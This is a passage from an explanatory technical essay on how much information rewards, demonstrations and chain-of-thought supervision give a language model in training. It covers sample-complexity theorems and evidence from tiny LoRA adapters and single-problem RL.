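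$$I(G;Z) \le I(F_{1:T};Z\mid\tau) \le H(F_{1:T}\mid\tau) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 k_t$$

The first two inequalities hold for the same reasons as in the one-bit bound. The last holds because the entropy of a sequence is at most the sum of its parts' entropies, and a part with $k_t$ possible values has at most $\log_2 k_t$ bits of entropy.

A pass-or-fail verdict on each of a solution's $T$ tokens carries at most $T$ bits. If the teacher instead supplies the right token at each position from a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is $16.6\,T$ bits. The same limit applies to a solution of $T$ tokens the teacher writes itself.

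With binary feedback, an episode can reach the limit exactly. When the student guesses a string of $T$ binary digits, as in the earlier ten-digit example, a verdict on each digit reveals all $T$ bits, because the digits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the student knew that all the digits were the same, the first verdict would provide one bit and the rest none.

### Beirami's objection

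In the online debate after Schulman's post, the researcher Ahmad Beirami argued that the value of a correct demonstration depends on how rarely the student would have succeeded on its own, and that O(1) versus O(T) was the wrong comparison. If random attempts succeed with probability $\alpha$, the demonstration provides $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits about which attempts are right, regardless of its length.

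To derive this, suppose that there are $M$ possible attempts and that the student chooses among them at random. An unknown set $C$, containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the attempts, is correct. A teacher picks one correct attempt $Y$ at random and shows it to the student. Then

$$I(Y;C) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid C) = \log_2 M - \log_2(\alpha M) = \log_2\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The entropy $H(Y\mid C)$ measures how unsure someone who knew the set $C$ would still be about which of its $\alpha M$ members the teacher would pick. The value of $H(Y)$ assumes that, before seeing the demonstration, the student considers all $M$ attempts equally likely to be the one the teacher shows.

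The length of an attempt cancels out of the formula. If an attempt consists of 30 binary choices and one attempt in 1,024 is correct, $H(Y)$ is 30 bits and $H(Y\mid C)$ is 20, so the demonstration provides 10 bits about $C$. If an attempt consists of 60 binary choices and the same fraction is correct, the demonstration still provides 60 − 50 = 10 bits. The 30 additional bits of surprisal only identify which correct solution the teacher picked.

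Real students and teachers can break these assumptions. A student that could already recognize every correct attempt would learn nothing about $C$ from a demonstration, even if it rarely produced a correct attempt itself. If half of a teacher's demonstrations are wrong and the student cannot tell which, each demonstration provides 4 bits instead of 10, assuming the teacher also picks at random among the wrong attempts.

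A student without a teacher could find a correct attempt by trial and error. With $\alpha = 1/1{,}024$, this takes 1,024 attempts on average. If the verdicts are independent, each provides $h(\alpha) = 0.0112$ bits, where $h$ is the entropy of a pass-or-fail outcome. The search therefore provides $h(\alpha)/\alpha$, or about 11.4 bits, on average by the first success. Of these, 10 come from the success and 1.4 from the failures, each of which rules out one attempt.

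| Pass rate α | Bits from one demonstration | Average attempts to a first success | Bits from the whole search | Demonstration's bits relative to one reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 times |
| 1/8 | 3 | 8 | 4.3 | 5.5 times |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | 11.4 | 895 times |
| 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 21.4 | 980,000 times |

The demonstration thus provides slightly less information than the search, but it saves the student from generating about 5 million tokens if the pass rate is 1 in 1,024 and each attempt is 5,000 tokens long. At a pass rate of one half, a demonstration and a single reward each provide one bit, even though the demonstration supplies a training signal at all 5,000 positions and the reward is one number.

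### Demonstrations from the student's own attempts

A developer without a teacher can let the student attempt each problem many times and then fine-tune it on the successes. The loss covers every token, and each success provides $\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits, as a teacher's demonstration would. But the student needs $1/\alpha$ attempts on average to produce a success, so each attempt provides only $\alpha\log_2(1/\alpha)$ bits on average. This is 0.0098 bits at a pass rate of 1 in 1,024, and it peaks at 0.53 bits at a pass rate of 37%. The developer's filter uses only whether each attempt passed or failed, so the one-bit bound applies and the information per attempt is again O(1).

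Fine-tuning on successes also ignores the information in the failures. At a pass rate of one half, an outcome reward provides 1 bit per attempt, so half of the information comes from failed attempts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* observes that such fine-tuning works less well than policy gradients, and ignoring the failures may be one reason.

Getting a verified demonstration takes fewer attempts with a stronger teacher because its pass rate is higher. If the teacher solves half of the problems that the student solves once in 1,024 attempts, a verified demonstration takes on average two attempts by the teacher instead of 1,024 by the student.

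### Information about the teacher and about the task

Much of the surprisal in a teacher's text comes from random sampling and carries no information about the teacher. Suppose a student knows that its teacher is one of two equally likely models. Model A opens 75% of its solutions with "First" and 25% with "Let", and model B does the reverse. The opening word has 1 bit of surprisal, but it provides only 0.19 bits about which model the teacher is. The other 0.81 bits come from the teacher's random choice of word. Seeing the teacher's full distribution over opening words would identify the model with certainty, which provides 1 bit. But if both openings lead to a correct solution equally often, none of this information helps the student solve the problem.

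The claim that distillation teaches O(N) bits is best understood as a claim about the teacher's behaviour. Each token can provide up to $\log_2 V$ bits of new evidence about how the teacher writes, although in practice the evidence from different tokens overlaps. Whether it is also evidence about the task depends on what the developer wants. If the developer wants the student to reproduce the teacher's style, the teacher's choice between "First" and "Let" is part of the task.

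The two also coincide when a problem has one correct solution and every token in it is an independent choice that the student must get right. Length then returns to Beirami's formula through the pass rate. If the student makes each of $n$ necessary choices correctly with probability $c$, its pass rate is $\alpha = c^n$ and a demonstration provides

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\alpha} = n\log_2\frac{1}{c}$$

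If a solution requires $n$ choices, each with even odds, those choices give $n$ bits. Most solutions contain far fewer necessary choices than tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on ten such choices and the rest is routine algebra and explanation, it provides 10 bits about how to reach the answer, or 0.01 bits per token.

A student that sees only the text isn't told which ten choices mattered. Morris and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning must therefore treat all tokens as equally informative and store the irrelevant details along with the useful structure. Their claim is too strong for a large and varied set of demonstrations, because wording that changes from one solution to the next partly averages out, while the student learns a recurring method more strongly. But averaging cannot remove a habit that appears in every solution, such as opening with "Let".

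Demonstrations may also contain more guidance about individual tokens than ordinary imitation uses. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method that infers which rewards would explain an expert's behaviour. They extracted a reward for each token from a fine-tuned model and used these rewards to train it further with reinforcement learning, which improved its results on instruction-following tests. These rewards still come from the teacher's behaviour, so they can be as high for a harmless habit as for a necessary step.

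## How many training examples intermediate steps can save

A developer choosing whether to train a student model on worked solutions or final answers needs to know how many examples of each it would require. Learning theory gives an answer for simplified students. Full solutions cut the number of examples needed by a factor of hundreds on some tasks but save almost nothing on others, even though a full solution always supplies many more training signals than a final answer.

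### Learning from answers or from full chains

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets up the model that most of this work uses. The teacher is a next-token generator, a fixed rule $f$ that maps any text to exactly one next token. Given a prompt, it writes $T$ tokens one at a time. The first $T-1$ are intermediate reasoning, and the last is the answer. The student has a set of candidate rules $F$, its hypothesis class, which includes $f$.

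With end-to-end supervision, each training example contains a prompt and the teacher's final token. With chain-of-thought supervision, it contains the prompt and all $T$ of the teacher's tokens. In both cases, the test is whether the student gives the right final token for a new prompt. The sample complexity is the number of examples needed to guarantee an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

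An end-to-end example gives the student the right answer, while an outcome reward only indicates whether the student's own answer is right. The two are equally informative when the answer is yes or no, as most of these theorems assume. When many answers are possible, a reward usually provides less information, so the theorems understate the disadvantage of outcome rewards.

The simplest result covers a finite class $F$ of candidate rules. Suppose $F$ contains a million rules and we want an error rate of at most $\varepsilon = 1\%$ with confidence $1 - \delta = 95\%$. A rule that is wrong on more than 1% of prompts has less than a 1 in 20 million chance of matching the teacher's answers on 1,673 random prompts. The chance that any such rule among the million matches all 1,673 answers is therefore below 5%. This calculation doesn't depend on the length of the chain. Joshi and colleagues' general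 bound is proportional to $(\log|F| + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ whether the learner sees full chains or only final answers, so it shows no saving from full chains.

Counting the rules in a class is a crude way to measure it, because many of them may behave almost identically. The VC dimension $d$ is a finer measure: the largest number of prompts on which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. Joshi and colleagues proved that learning requires at most about $d\log T$ examples with full chains and at most about $dT$ with answers alone. Some classes do require about $dT$ examples when the student sees only answers. The difference arises because a student given $m$ full chains sees all $mT$ of their prefixes, and only the candidate rules' behaviour on those prefixes matters. A student given only the answers must also consider every chain that might have led to them,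 and there can be $2^T$ of those for each prompt.

Both results rely on the teacher using the same rule at every step, as a language model does. If each step had its own rule, learning could require a number of examples proportional to $T$, even with full chains.

### From constant to linear growth

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) removed the remaining dependence on the chain length $T$ when learning from full chains, for any class with a finite VC dimension. It also proved that the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone can grow at almost any rate, from constant to linear in $T$.

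One of their classes shows how linear growth arises. The teacher has a secret string of bits, and if a prompt matches the beginning of the string, the teacher continues the string one bit at a time. Suppose the string starts with 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 unpredictable bits. Suppose also that every prompt is 1 to 1,000 zeros long and the teacher writes 1,000 tokens. If the prompt has $k$ zeros, the answer is bit $k + 1{,}000$ of the string.

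An answer gives the learner only one bit, which is enough to answer only that prompt. A full chain also gives every earlier bit, so the learner can answer all shorter prompts too. After 99 random chains, only about 1% of new prompts will be longer than every prompt in the training set. With answers alone, it takes about 4,600 examples before the learner can answer 99% of prompts. If prompts could be ten times as long, answers alone would take about 46,000 examples, but 99 chains would still be enough.

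Hanneke and colleagues produced slower growth by restricting where the secret string can contain a 1. If the 1s can occur only at positions 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, shifted by an unknown amount, the VC dimension of the answers grows as $\sqrt{T}$, reaching 100 for chains of 10,000 tokens. If the string contains at most a single 1, in an unknown place, the dimension stays at 1 however long the chains are.

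In this last class, a chain of 10,000 tokens supervises 10,000 times as many tokens as an answer does, but nearly all of them are zeros. The number of examples needed with answers alone does not grow with $T$, so full chains can save at most a constant factor, and the saving cannot be predicted from the length of the chain. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no single measure like the VC dimension can both identify the classes where this number grows more slowly than linearly in $T$ and put a useful limit on that growth.

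Their bound for full chains included an extra factor that can be exponentially larger than $d$. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, removed this factor, proving that learning to reproduce an entire chain takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict one token. Li's algorithm is far too slow to run in practice. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, achieved the same rate for binary tokens by training several students on random resamples of the examples and choosing each token by majority vote. For chains of 10,000 tokens and 95% confidence, their formula gives 19 students. A single student that matches every training chain may still need a number of examples that grows with $\log T$. Voting avoids this growth because different students tend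 to make mistakes at different steps.

### How well a chain exposes a wrong rule

These results describe the worst case for a whole class. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measured how much chains help with a particular task. Let $h_\star$ be the teacher's rule and $h$ a rival. The information that separates them is

$$I(h_\star,h) = -\log \Pr_x\left[h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same chain and the same answer on } x\right]$$

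The CoT information $I(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest value of this quantity among all rivals that answer more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts wrongly. For a finite class $H$, the number of examples that suffices is

$$m = \frac{\log|H| + \log(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

The proof uses the same elimination argument. A bad rival agrees with the teacher on one example with probability at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$, and on all $m$ independent examples with probability at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. The probability that any bad rival agrees on all $m$ is therefore at most $|H|e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$, and setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

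Suppose a rival's answers differ from the teacher's on 1% of prompts, but its chains differ on half of them, including that 1%. Each answer then provides 0.0145 bits of evidence for telling the two apart, and each full chain provides 1 bit. Ruling out this rival with 95% confidence takes 299 answers or 5 chains. The table extends the calculation to a million rivals, all equally hard to distinguish from the teacher.

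| Prompts on which a rival's chain or answer differs | Information per example (bits) | Examples needed for a million rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (answers alone) | 0.0145 | 1,673 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 160 |
| 50% | 1 | 25 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 4 |

A chain of 10 tokens and one of 10,000 are equally useful here if they expose the rival on the same share of prompts.

Since $I(\varepsilon)$ is a minimum over all bad rivals, a single rival can remove the benefit of intermediate steps. The formula again gives 1,673 examples if one rival reproduces every intermediate step and still gets 1% of answers wrong, or if the intermediate steps have nothing to do with the answer. If the chain spells out the teacher's entire rule, one example is enough. The dependence on $I(\varepsilon)$ is unavoidable, because with fewer than $\log(1/\delta)/I(\varepsilon)$ examples, there is at least a probability $\delta$ that some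 bad rival still fits all the data.

Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula by simulating two kinds of task. The students were search procedures rather than neural networks. Each found every rule consistent with its examples and picked one at random.

The first task used finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few states according to a fixed table. The answer is whether the machine finishes in an "accept" state, and the chain is the list of states it visited. For strings of ten symbols, the formula predicted that finding a rule with no errors would take about 600 times fewer examples with full chains than with answers alone. The measured saving was between 100 and 1,000 times, although each chain added only ten labels to the answer. The incorrect machines that are hardest to rule out accept almost the same strings as the correct one but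 pass through different states, which the chain reveals. When the student saw only the first part of each chain, the predicted gain rose with the number of visible states and then levelled off.

In the second task, the rule gave each of the last eight bits a weight of −1, 0 or 1, and wrote a 1 if the weighted sum was at least zero. After 16 steps, the closest wrong rule gave the wrong answer on about 5% of inputs, while every wrong rule produced a chain that differed from the correct one on at least 27%. The formula predicted that training on 16 labels per example instead of one would reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of six, and in the simulation the factor was about five. In the automaton task, using 11 labels instead of one had reduced it by a factor in the hundreds.

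### Teachers that sample their tokens

Language models draw tokens at random, so a chain shows only one of many paths the teacher might have taken. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, extended the theory to such teachers. Their student must estimate the probability that the final token will be 1, and they measure its error $\varepsilon$ by forward KL. For binary chains of $T$ tokens and a confidence of two thirds, they proved that

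$$m_{\text{answers}}(\varepsilon) \le \frac{40\,T}{\varepsilon}\left(1 + m_{\text{chains}}(\varepsilon/24)\right)$$

Learning from answers alone can therefore require on the order of $T/\varepsilon$ times as many examples as learning from full chains, but no more, if the student with full chains must meet a 24 times stricter error target. Without that adjustment, the ratio has no general limit, and Doron-Arad and colleagues built classes in which it is arbitrarily large.

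The proof tries every possible value of the missing tokens. Suppose a student could learn the task from $n$ full chains. A student with only the prompts can list all $2^{nT}$ possible sets of $n$ chains and learn a predictor from each. One set matches the chains the teacher wrote, so one predictor is as good as if the student had seen them. Choosing well among $K$ predictors takes about $\log K/\varepsilon$ examples with answers. Here $K = 2^{nT}$, so $\log K$ is proportional to $nT$.

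Some classes incur the full penalty. In one of them, each step of a chain reveals a hidden bit through a coin with odds of 75 to 25. The final token also depends on a hidden bit, but at $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ its odds are only 58 to 42, so the bias takes many more samples to detect.

Doron-Arad and colleagues analysed a more natural class, in which the teacher's next-token probability is a logistic function of the last $d$ tokens. For chains of $d^2$ tokens, a learner needs at most about $d/\varepsilon$ examples if it sees the full chains and about $d^2/\varepsilon$ if it sees only the answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. If $d$ is 100, a chain contains 10,000 tokens, and seeing all of them lowers the bound by a factor of roughly 100. For a finite class of generators, they obtained the same error guarantee for both kinds of supervision.

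### Rewards for steps and rewards for outcomes

In reinforcement learning, process supervision gives the student a reward for each step of an episode, while outcome supervision gives only the total reward. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, if the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, outcome supervision needs more examples than process supervision by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

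Their student has $n$ episodes of $H$ steps that some policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ produced. From a class $R$ of possible step-reward functions, it chooses the one whose sums best fit the observed totals. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the completed data to any algorithm designed for process supervision. If the true reward function is in $R$, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

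$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi,\pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ reach a given state and take a given action there. The guarantee is useful only if $C$ is moderate for every policy the student might end up with. The polynomial factors can also be large. Solving for $n$ gives a factor of $H^3$, which is 1,000 for a ten-step episode, although the $n$ actually needed may be lower than this upper bound.

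As an example of what the coverage assumption allows, suppose there are 20 rooms in a row, each with two doors to the next room. A policy that picks doors at random uses each door half the time, so $C$ is at most 2 for any other policy. Yet it follows any particular route through all 20 rooms only once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. Earlier analyses of outcome rewards depended on this much larger number, but Jia and colleagues showed that $C$ is enough.

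This improvement largely disappears for language models that choose one token at a time, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. A language model's state is its entire prefix, so two different token sequences never lead to the same state. The coefficient $C$ then compares the probabilities of whole episodes. If training raises a student's pass rate on a problem from 1 in 1,024 to one half, at least one successful episode must become at least 512 times as likely, so $C$ is at least 512. The theorem therefore does not establish that outcome rewards are nearly as good as step rewards for a problem the student rarely solves.

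Jia and colleagues assumed a fixed dataset. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied students that must gather their own episodes by exploring. Their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ and to a coefficient for how well a single dataset could cover every policy. But they constructed problems with only two steps in which learning from outcome rewards requires a number of episodes exponential in $d$, the number of parameters in the reward function. With a reward after each of the two steps, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough.

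A student can also construct step rewards from outcomes. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy can be used as step rewards without changing which policy is best. Suppose a student opens a proof in one of two ways, equally often. After opening A, it succeeds 90% of the time, and no continuation does better. After opening B, it succeeds half the time, but the best continuation always works. The student's overall success rate is 70%, and the best plan is to open with B and follow that continuation.

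If each step's reward is the chance of success after it, plan A gets 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 and plan B gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the student would choose A. If the reward is instead the step's advantage, which is the change in that chance, plan A gets 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 and plan B gets −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3. These totals equal each plan's success rate minus the 0.7 chance of success before the first step, so they correctly rank B above A. The student can estimate the advantages from outcomes alone, by finishing each partial proof many times and checking the results.

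### Computation, exploration and unsuitable teachers

Sample complexity does not include the time a student needs to process its examples, and intermediate steps may help most by reducing that time. Doron-Arad and colleagues' guessing argument would require $2^{100{,}000}$ runs for 100 prompts with chains of 1,000 tokens. Joshi and colleagues studied a class in which each token depends on whether a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits passes a threshold. With full chains, every step gives the student one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard software solves such systems quickly. They proved that no algorithm can learn the class from answers alone in polynomial time, under a hardness assumption that follows from the security of common cryptography. They do not know whether full chains also reduce the number of examples needed for this class when $T$ is large. Even when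 a bound shows no saving in examples, full chains may therefore save an enormous amount of computation.

In the imitation theorems, the student also learns only from the teacher's examples on randomly drawn prompts and never receives feedback on text it wrote itself. The theorems therefore don't count the attempts needed to find a first success when the pass rate is low. The theorems for full chains also don't address how errors grow after a student's first mistake, because most of them count a chain as wrong from that point on. They also assume a single correct output for each prompt, which Hanneke and colleagues note is unrealistic for tasks such as theorem proving, where many proofs are valid.

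Finally, most of the theorems assume that the student's hypothesis class contains the teacher's rule. A large teacher may multiply two four-digit numbers in a single step that a small student cannot reproduce, even if the student could reach the same product by writing out more steps. In their work on CoT information, Altabaa and colleagues describe an extreme case in which some rule in the student's class gets every answer right but no rule matches any of the teacher's chains. Minimizing errors on full chains then cannot distinguish the correct rule from the others, because every rule fails on every chain. The student could still learn the task by training on the answers alone.

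## Why few reward bits can be enough: evidence from tiny adapters

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt, yet reinforcement learning can nearly double a model's score on competition maths. One explanation is that the model needs only a few bits because it already has most of the required skills. If so, it should take very little storage to record what training changes. Researchers have tested this prediction by training only a small number of parameters, in one case 13.

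### Rank-1 adapters

Most of a language model's parameters are entries in large matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, and $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices that together form an adapter. The rank is the number of columns in $B$, which equals the number of rows in $A$. Training every entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix means adjusting 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has only 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192.

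Thinking Machines compared adapters of different ranks with full fine-tuning, which trains every parameter. Its researchers used policy gradients to train Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and harder ones from MATH. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of the experiment. The researchers chose a Llama model because the Qwen models, which many similar studies use, were pretrained on data that improves their maths, so it is harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

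The bit count predicts this result. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The true total is probably much lower. If each problem has a single correct answer, the rewards for its 32 attempts provide at most log₂ 33 ≈ 5 bits per problem, or about 50,000 bits for the whole run. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million parameters, which could hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

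Thinking Machines applied the same count to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step. That makes 5.3 million episodes with at most one bit each, so Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. On a smaller scale, *Tina* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA and reinforcement learning, and it became competitive with the best reinforcement-learning models built on the same base.

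By contrast, when Thinking Machines used supervised fine-tuning to train adapters of ranks 1 to 512 on written examples, the low-rank ones matched full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind. The lower the rank, the sooner this happened, as we would expect if the adapters were running out of capacity to store information from the examples.

An adapter's placement matters as well as its capacity. Adapters on the model's attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on its other large matrices, even in reinforcement learning on MATH, where both could store far more information than the rewards could provide.

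### Thirteen parameters

A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters is still much larger than the bit count requires. Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to find out how far the adapter could shrink. Its correction is

$$U\Sigma M V^\top, \quad \text{where } M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \cdots + v_uP_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a singular value decomposition of $W$, which splits a matrix into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly the matrix acts along each. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest few, two in the main experiments. The $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices, so training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which control how the kept directions mix. Different matrices in the model can share the same $v_i$, so the entire adapter can be a single number. An adapter of 13 parameters at 16 bits each takes 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

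Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, either with GRPO or with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. The best learning rate depends on adapter size, so they tried seven rates at each size and kept the best, averaging over three random seeds. They report that the untrained model scored 76%.

| Training method | 13 parameters | 120 parameters |
|---|---|---|
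| GRPO | 91% | 95% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning needed adapters 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO.

The paper is inconsistent about the starting score. Its main results table lists the untrained 7-billion-parameter model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 3-billion-parameter version at 76.0%. If 88.2% is right, training 13 parameters with GRPO added about 3 points instead of 15, and supervised fine-tuning made the model worse. The table takes its untrained scores from an earlier study, so different prompts or grading may explain the discrepancy. GRPO beats supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters whichever starting score is right, but the size of its gain is uncertain.

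Harder problems left more room for improvement. Morris and colleagues also trained on 8,523 difficult problems, with eight attempts at each, and averaged the scores on six maths benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | 13 or 16 parameters | 196 or 252 parameters | All parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
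| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | – | 43.7 | 59.5 |

Training 13 parameters gave the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model 66% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave it 87%. Training 16 parameters gave the 3-billion-parameter model only 29%. Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters across the Qwen2.5 family. They suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer.

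Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to perform equally well. They barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, while a Qwen model gained about five points from training just one. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case the adapter might only have made the model better at recalling them.

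The comparison with supervised fine-tuning also changes two things at once. The GRPO student learned from a sparse signal on text it generated itself, while the supervised student learned from a dense signal on text from another source. The supervised student could therefore have done poorly because the text was unfamiliar rather than because of the number of bits.

### Adapter size is a poor measure of information

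In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher with reinforcement learning and a rank-64 adapter. A TinyLoRA student then wrote 102,400 episodes and learned from the teacher's score for every token. The student's adapter had 3,984 trainable numbers. The researchers rounded each number to one of five values and compressed the result. The compressed adapters ranged from 3,426 bits for programming to 7,987 bits for database queries. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

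A dense signal can therefore also produce a tiny update. On maths, this method reached 10% higher training rewards than direct reinforcement learning with the same kind of adapter and the same number of steps. This makes it more likely that unfamiliar text, or irrelevant detail in it, caused the problems in Morris and colleagues' supervised runs.

The GSM8K runs also provide direct evidence that the amount of information an adapter can store differs from the amount rewards can carry. Training made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, for a total of 90,000 attempts, whose rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits. The adapter could store only 208 bits. Its success fits the claim that rewards provide few bits, but it would have been just as possible if each attempt had provided a hundred bits and training had discarded nearly all of them. An adapter's size limits how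 much information training can leave in the model, regardless of how much the training signal provides.

A 2026 student project at Stanford varied the density of the signal and the rank of the adapter together. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on MATH. The reward came once per episode, once per reasoning step, or at every token from a larger teacher. Gernitis predicted that denser rewards would need higher ranks, but found no such trend:

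| Reward | Accuracy at rank 1 | Accuracy with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Once per episode | 55.0% | 55.3% |
| Once per step (best point in training) | 46.7% | 48.3% |
| At every token | 42.7% | 42.0% |

The untrained model scored 37.5%, so the sparsest reward also produced the largest gain.

Gernitis concludes that the results falsify the prediction, but this small study could hardly have confirmed it. Each run had 1,600 episodes of up to 1,536 tokens, or at most 2.5 million tokens. If the teacher's scores carried a quarter of a bit per token, they would total about 600,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly 1 million parameters and could hold about 2 million bits, so even the densest reward would probably not have filled it. Each score also has an error of about 5 points because the test set had only 100 problems.

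### How a few bits can change so much

The 208 bits in a TinyLoRA adapter may select behaviour that the model can already produce. Similarly, a 13-digit ISBN is enough to identify a book to a bookseller who stocks it, though nobody could reconstruct the book from the number.

Morris and colleagues explain how training on rewards might find such behaviour. Features of an attempt that affect success correlate with the reward and other features do not, so over many samples the useful signal builds up while the rest cancels out. Suppose half of a student's attempts include a check of the arithmetic, and attempts succeed 60% of the time with a check and 40% without one. Half of the attempts also open with "Let", which makes no difference to success. Over 10,000 attempts, the difference in success rate will be about 20 percentage points for checking and about zero for "Let", each with a standard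 error of 1 point. Training therefore pushes the student toward checking but has no consistent effect on how it opens. By contrast, a student that imitates a teacher who always checks and always opens with "Let" will learn both habits equally.

This example also suggests why such a small adapter can hold what a model learns from 90,000 rewards. The model may need thousands of rewards to learn that checking helps, but "check more often" takes very few bits to store and applies to every problem.

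The blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that reward bits are worth more because they concern the right objective. It observes that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains within ten steps, while next-token prediction almost never does. The update is noisier than the essay suggests when it describes the reward bit as all signal. It multiplies that bit by the gradient of thousands of sampled tokens, most of which had no effect on the outcome, so the signal becomes clear only after averaging over many attempts.

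Changing a small share of tokens can produce most of the gain from RL training. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO, which raised accuracy on 120 AIME competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's top choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

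The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to begin with this word alone raised its accuracy to 13.2% and produced 35% of the gain from training. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits, so at least part of the improvement has a very short description. The rest is harder to describe briefly. Solutions with inserted tokens averaged 6,217 tokens, so each contained about 250 insertions, and the trained model had to choose each one. When Zhang and colleagues instead inserted the untrained model's top choice at such positions, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

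An adapter with a short description also cannot memorize the answers to its training problems. Zhu, Alur and Kang trained their maths student on 456,285 problems with an adapter of 7,726 bits, which is less than 0.02 bits per problem. Whatever the adapter stored must therefore help on many problems at once. From this reasoning they derived a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on the student's accuracy on new problems from the same source. In the four subjects they tested, the bound was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

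### Training on one problem

If rewards mainly select existing behaviour, a student should not need many different problems. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a 500-problem test, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave the same score.

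One of the problems that worked well is to find the speed of the wind on a sail, and its last step is to calculate the cube root of 2,048. The cube root is about 12.7, but the dataset lists 12.8 as the only correct answer. Before training, 6.3% of the model's attempts ended in 12.8 and 57.8% in 12.7. If we treat these frequencies as the model's uncertainty about which answer earns the reward, learning that it is 12.8 provides 4 bits, and later rewards only confirm it.

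The student nevertheless made 1,024 attempts at every step, and more than a million in total. Its accuracy on the problem was close to 100% before step 100, but its average score on six benchmarks rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a different problem, the average rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. This is consistent with the one-bit bound, which does not limit how much an update can change the student.

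Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to the model learning to present answers in the expected format, rather than learning maths, and they found the same when training on the full set. When they trained the model with no reward, using only a term that encourages varied output, its MATH500 score rose by 27.4 points. The reward still mattered in ordinary training. Nearly every problem they tried raised the score by about 30 points or more, except those on which the model hardly ever earned a reward.

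### Random rewards

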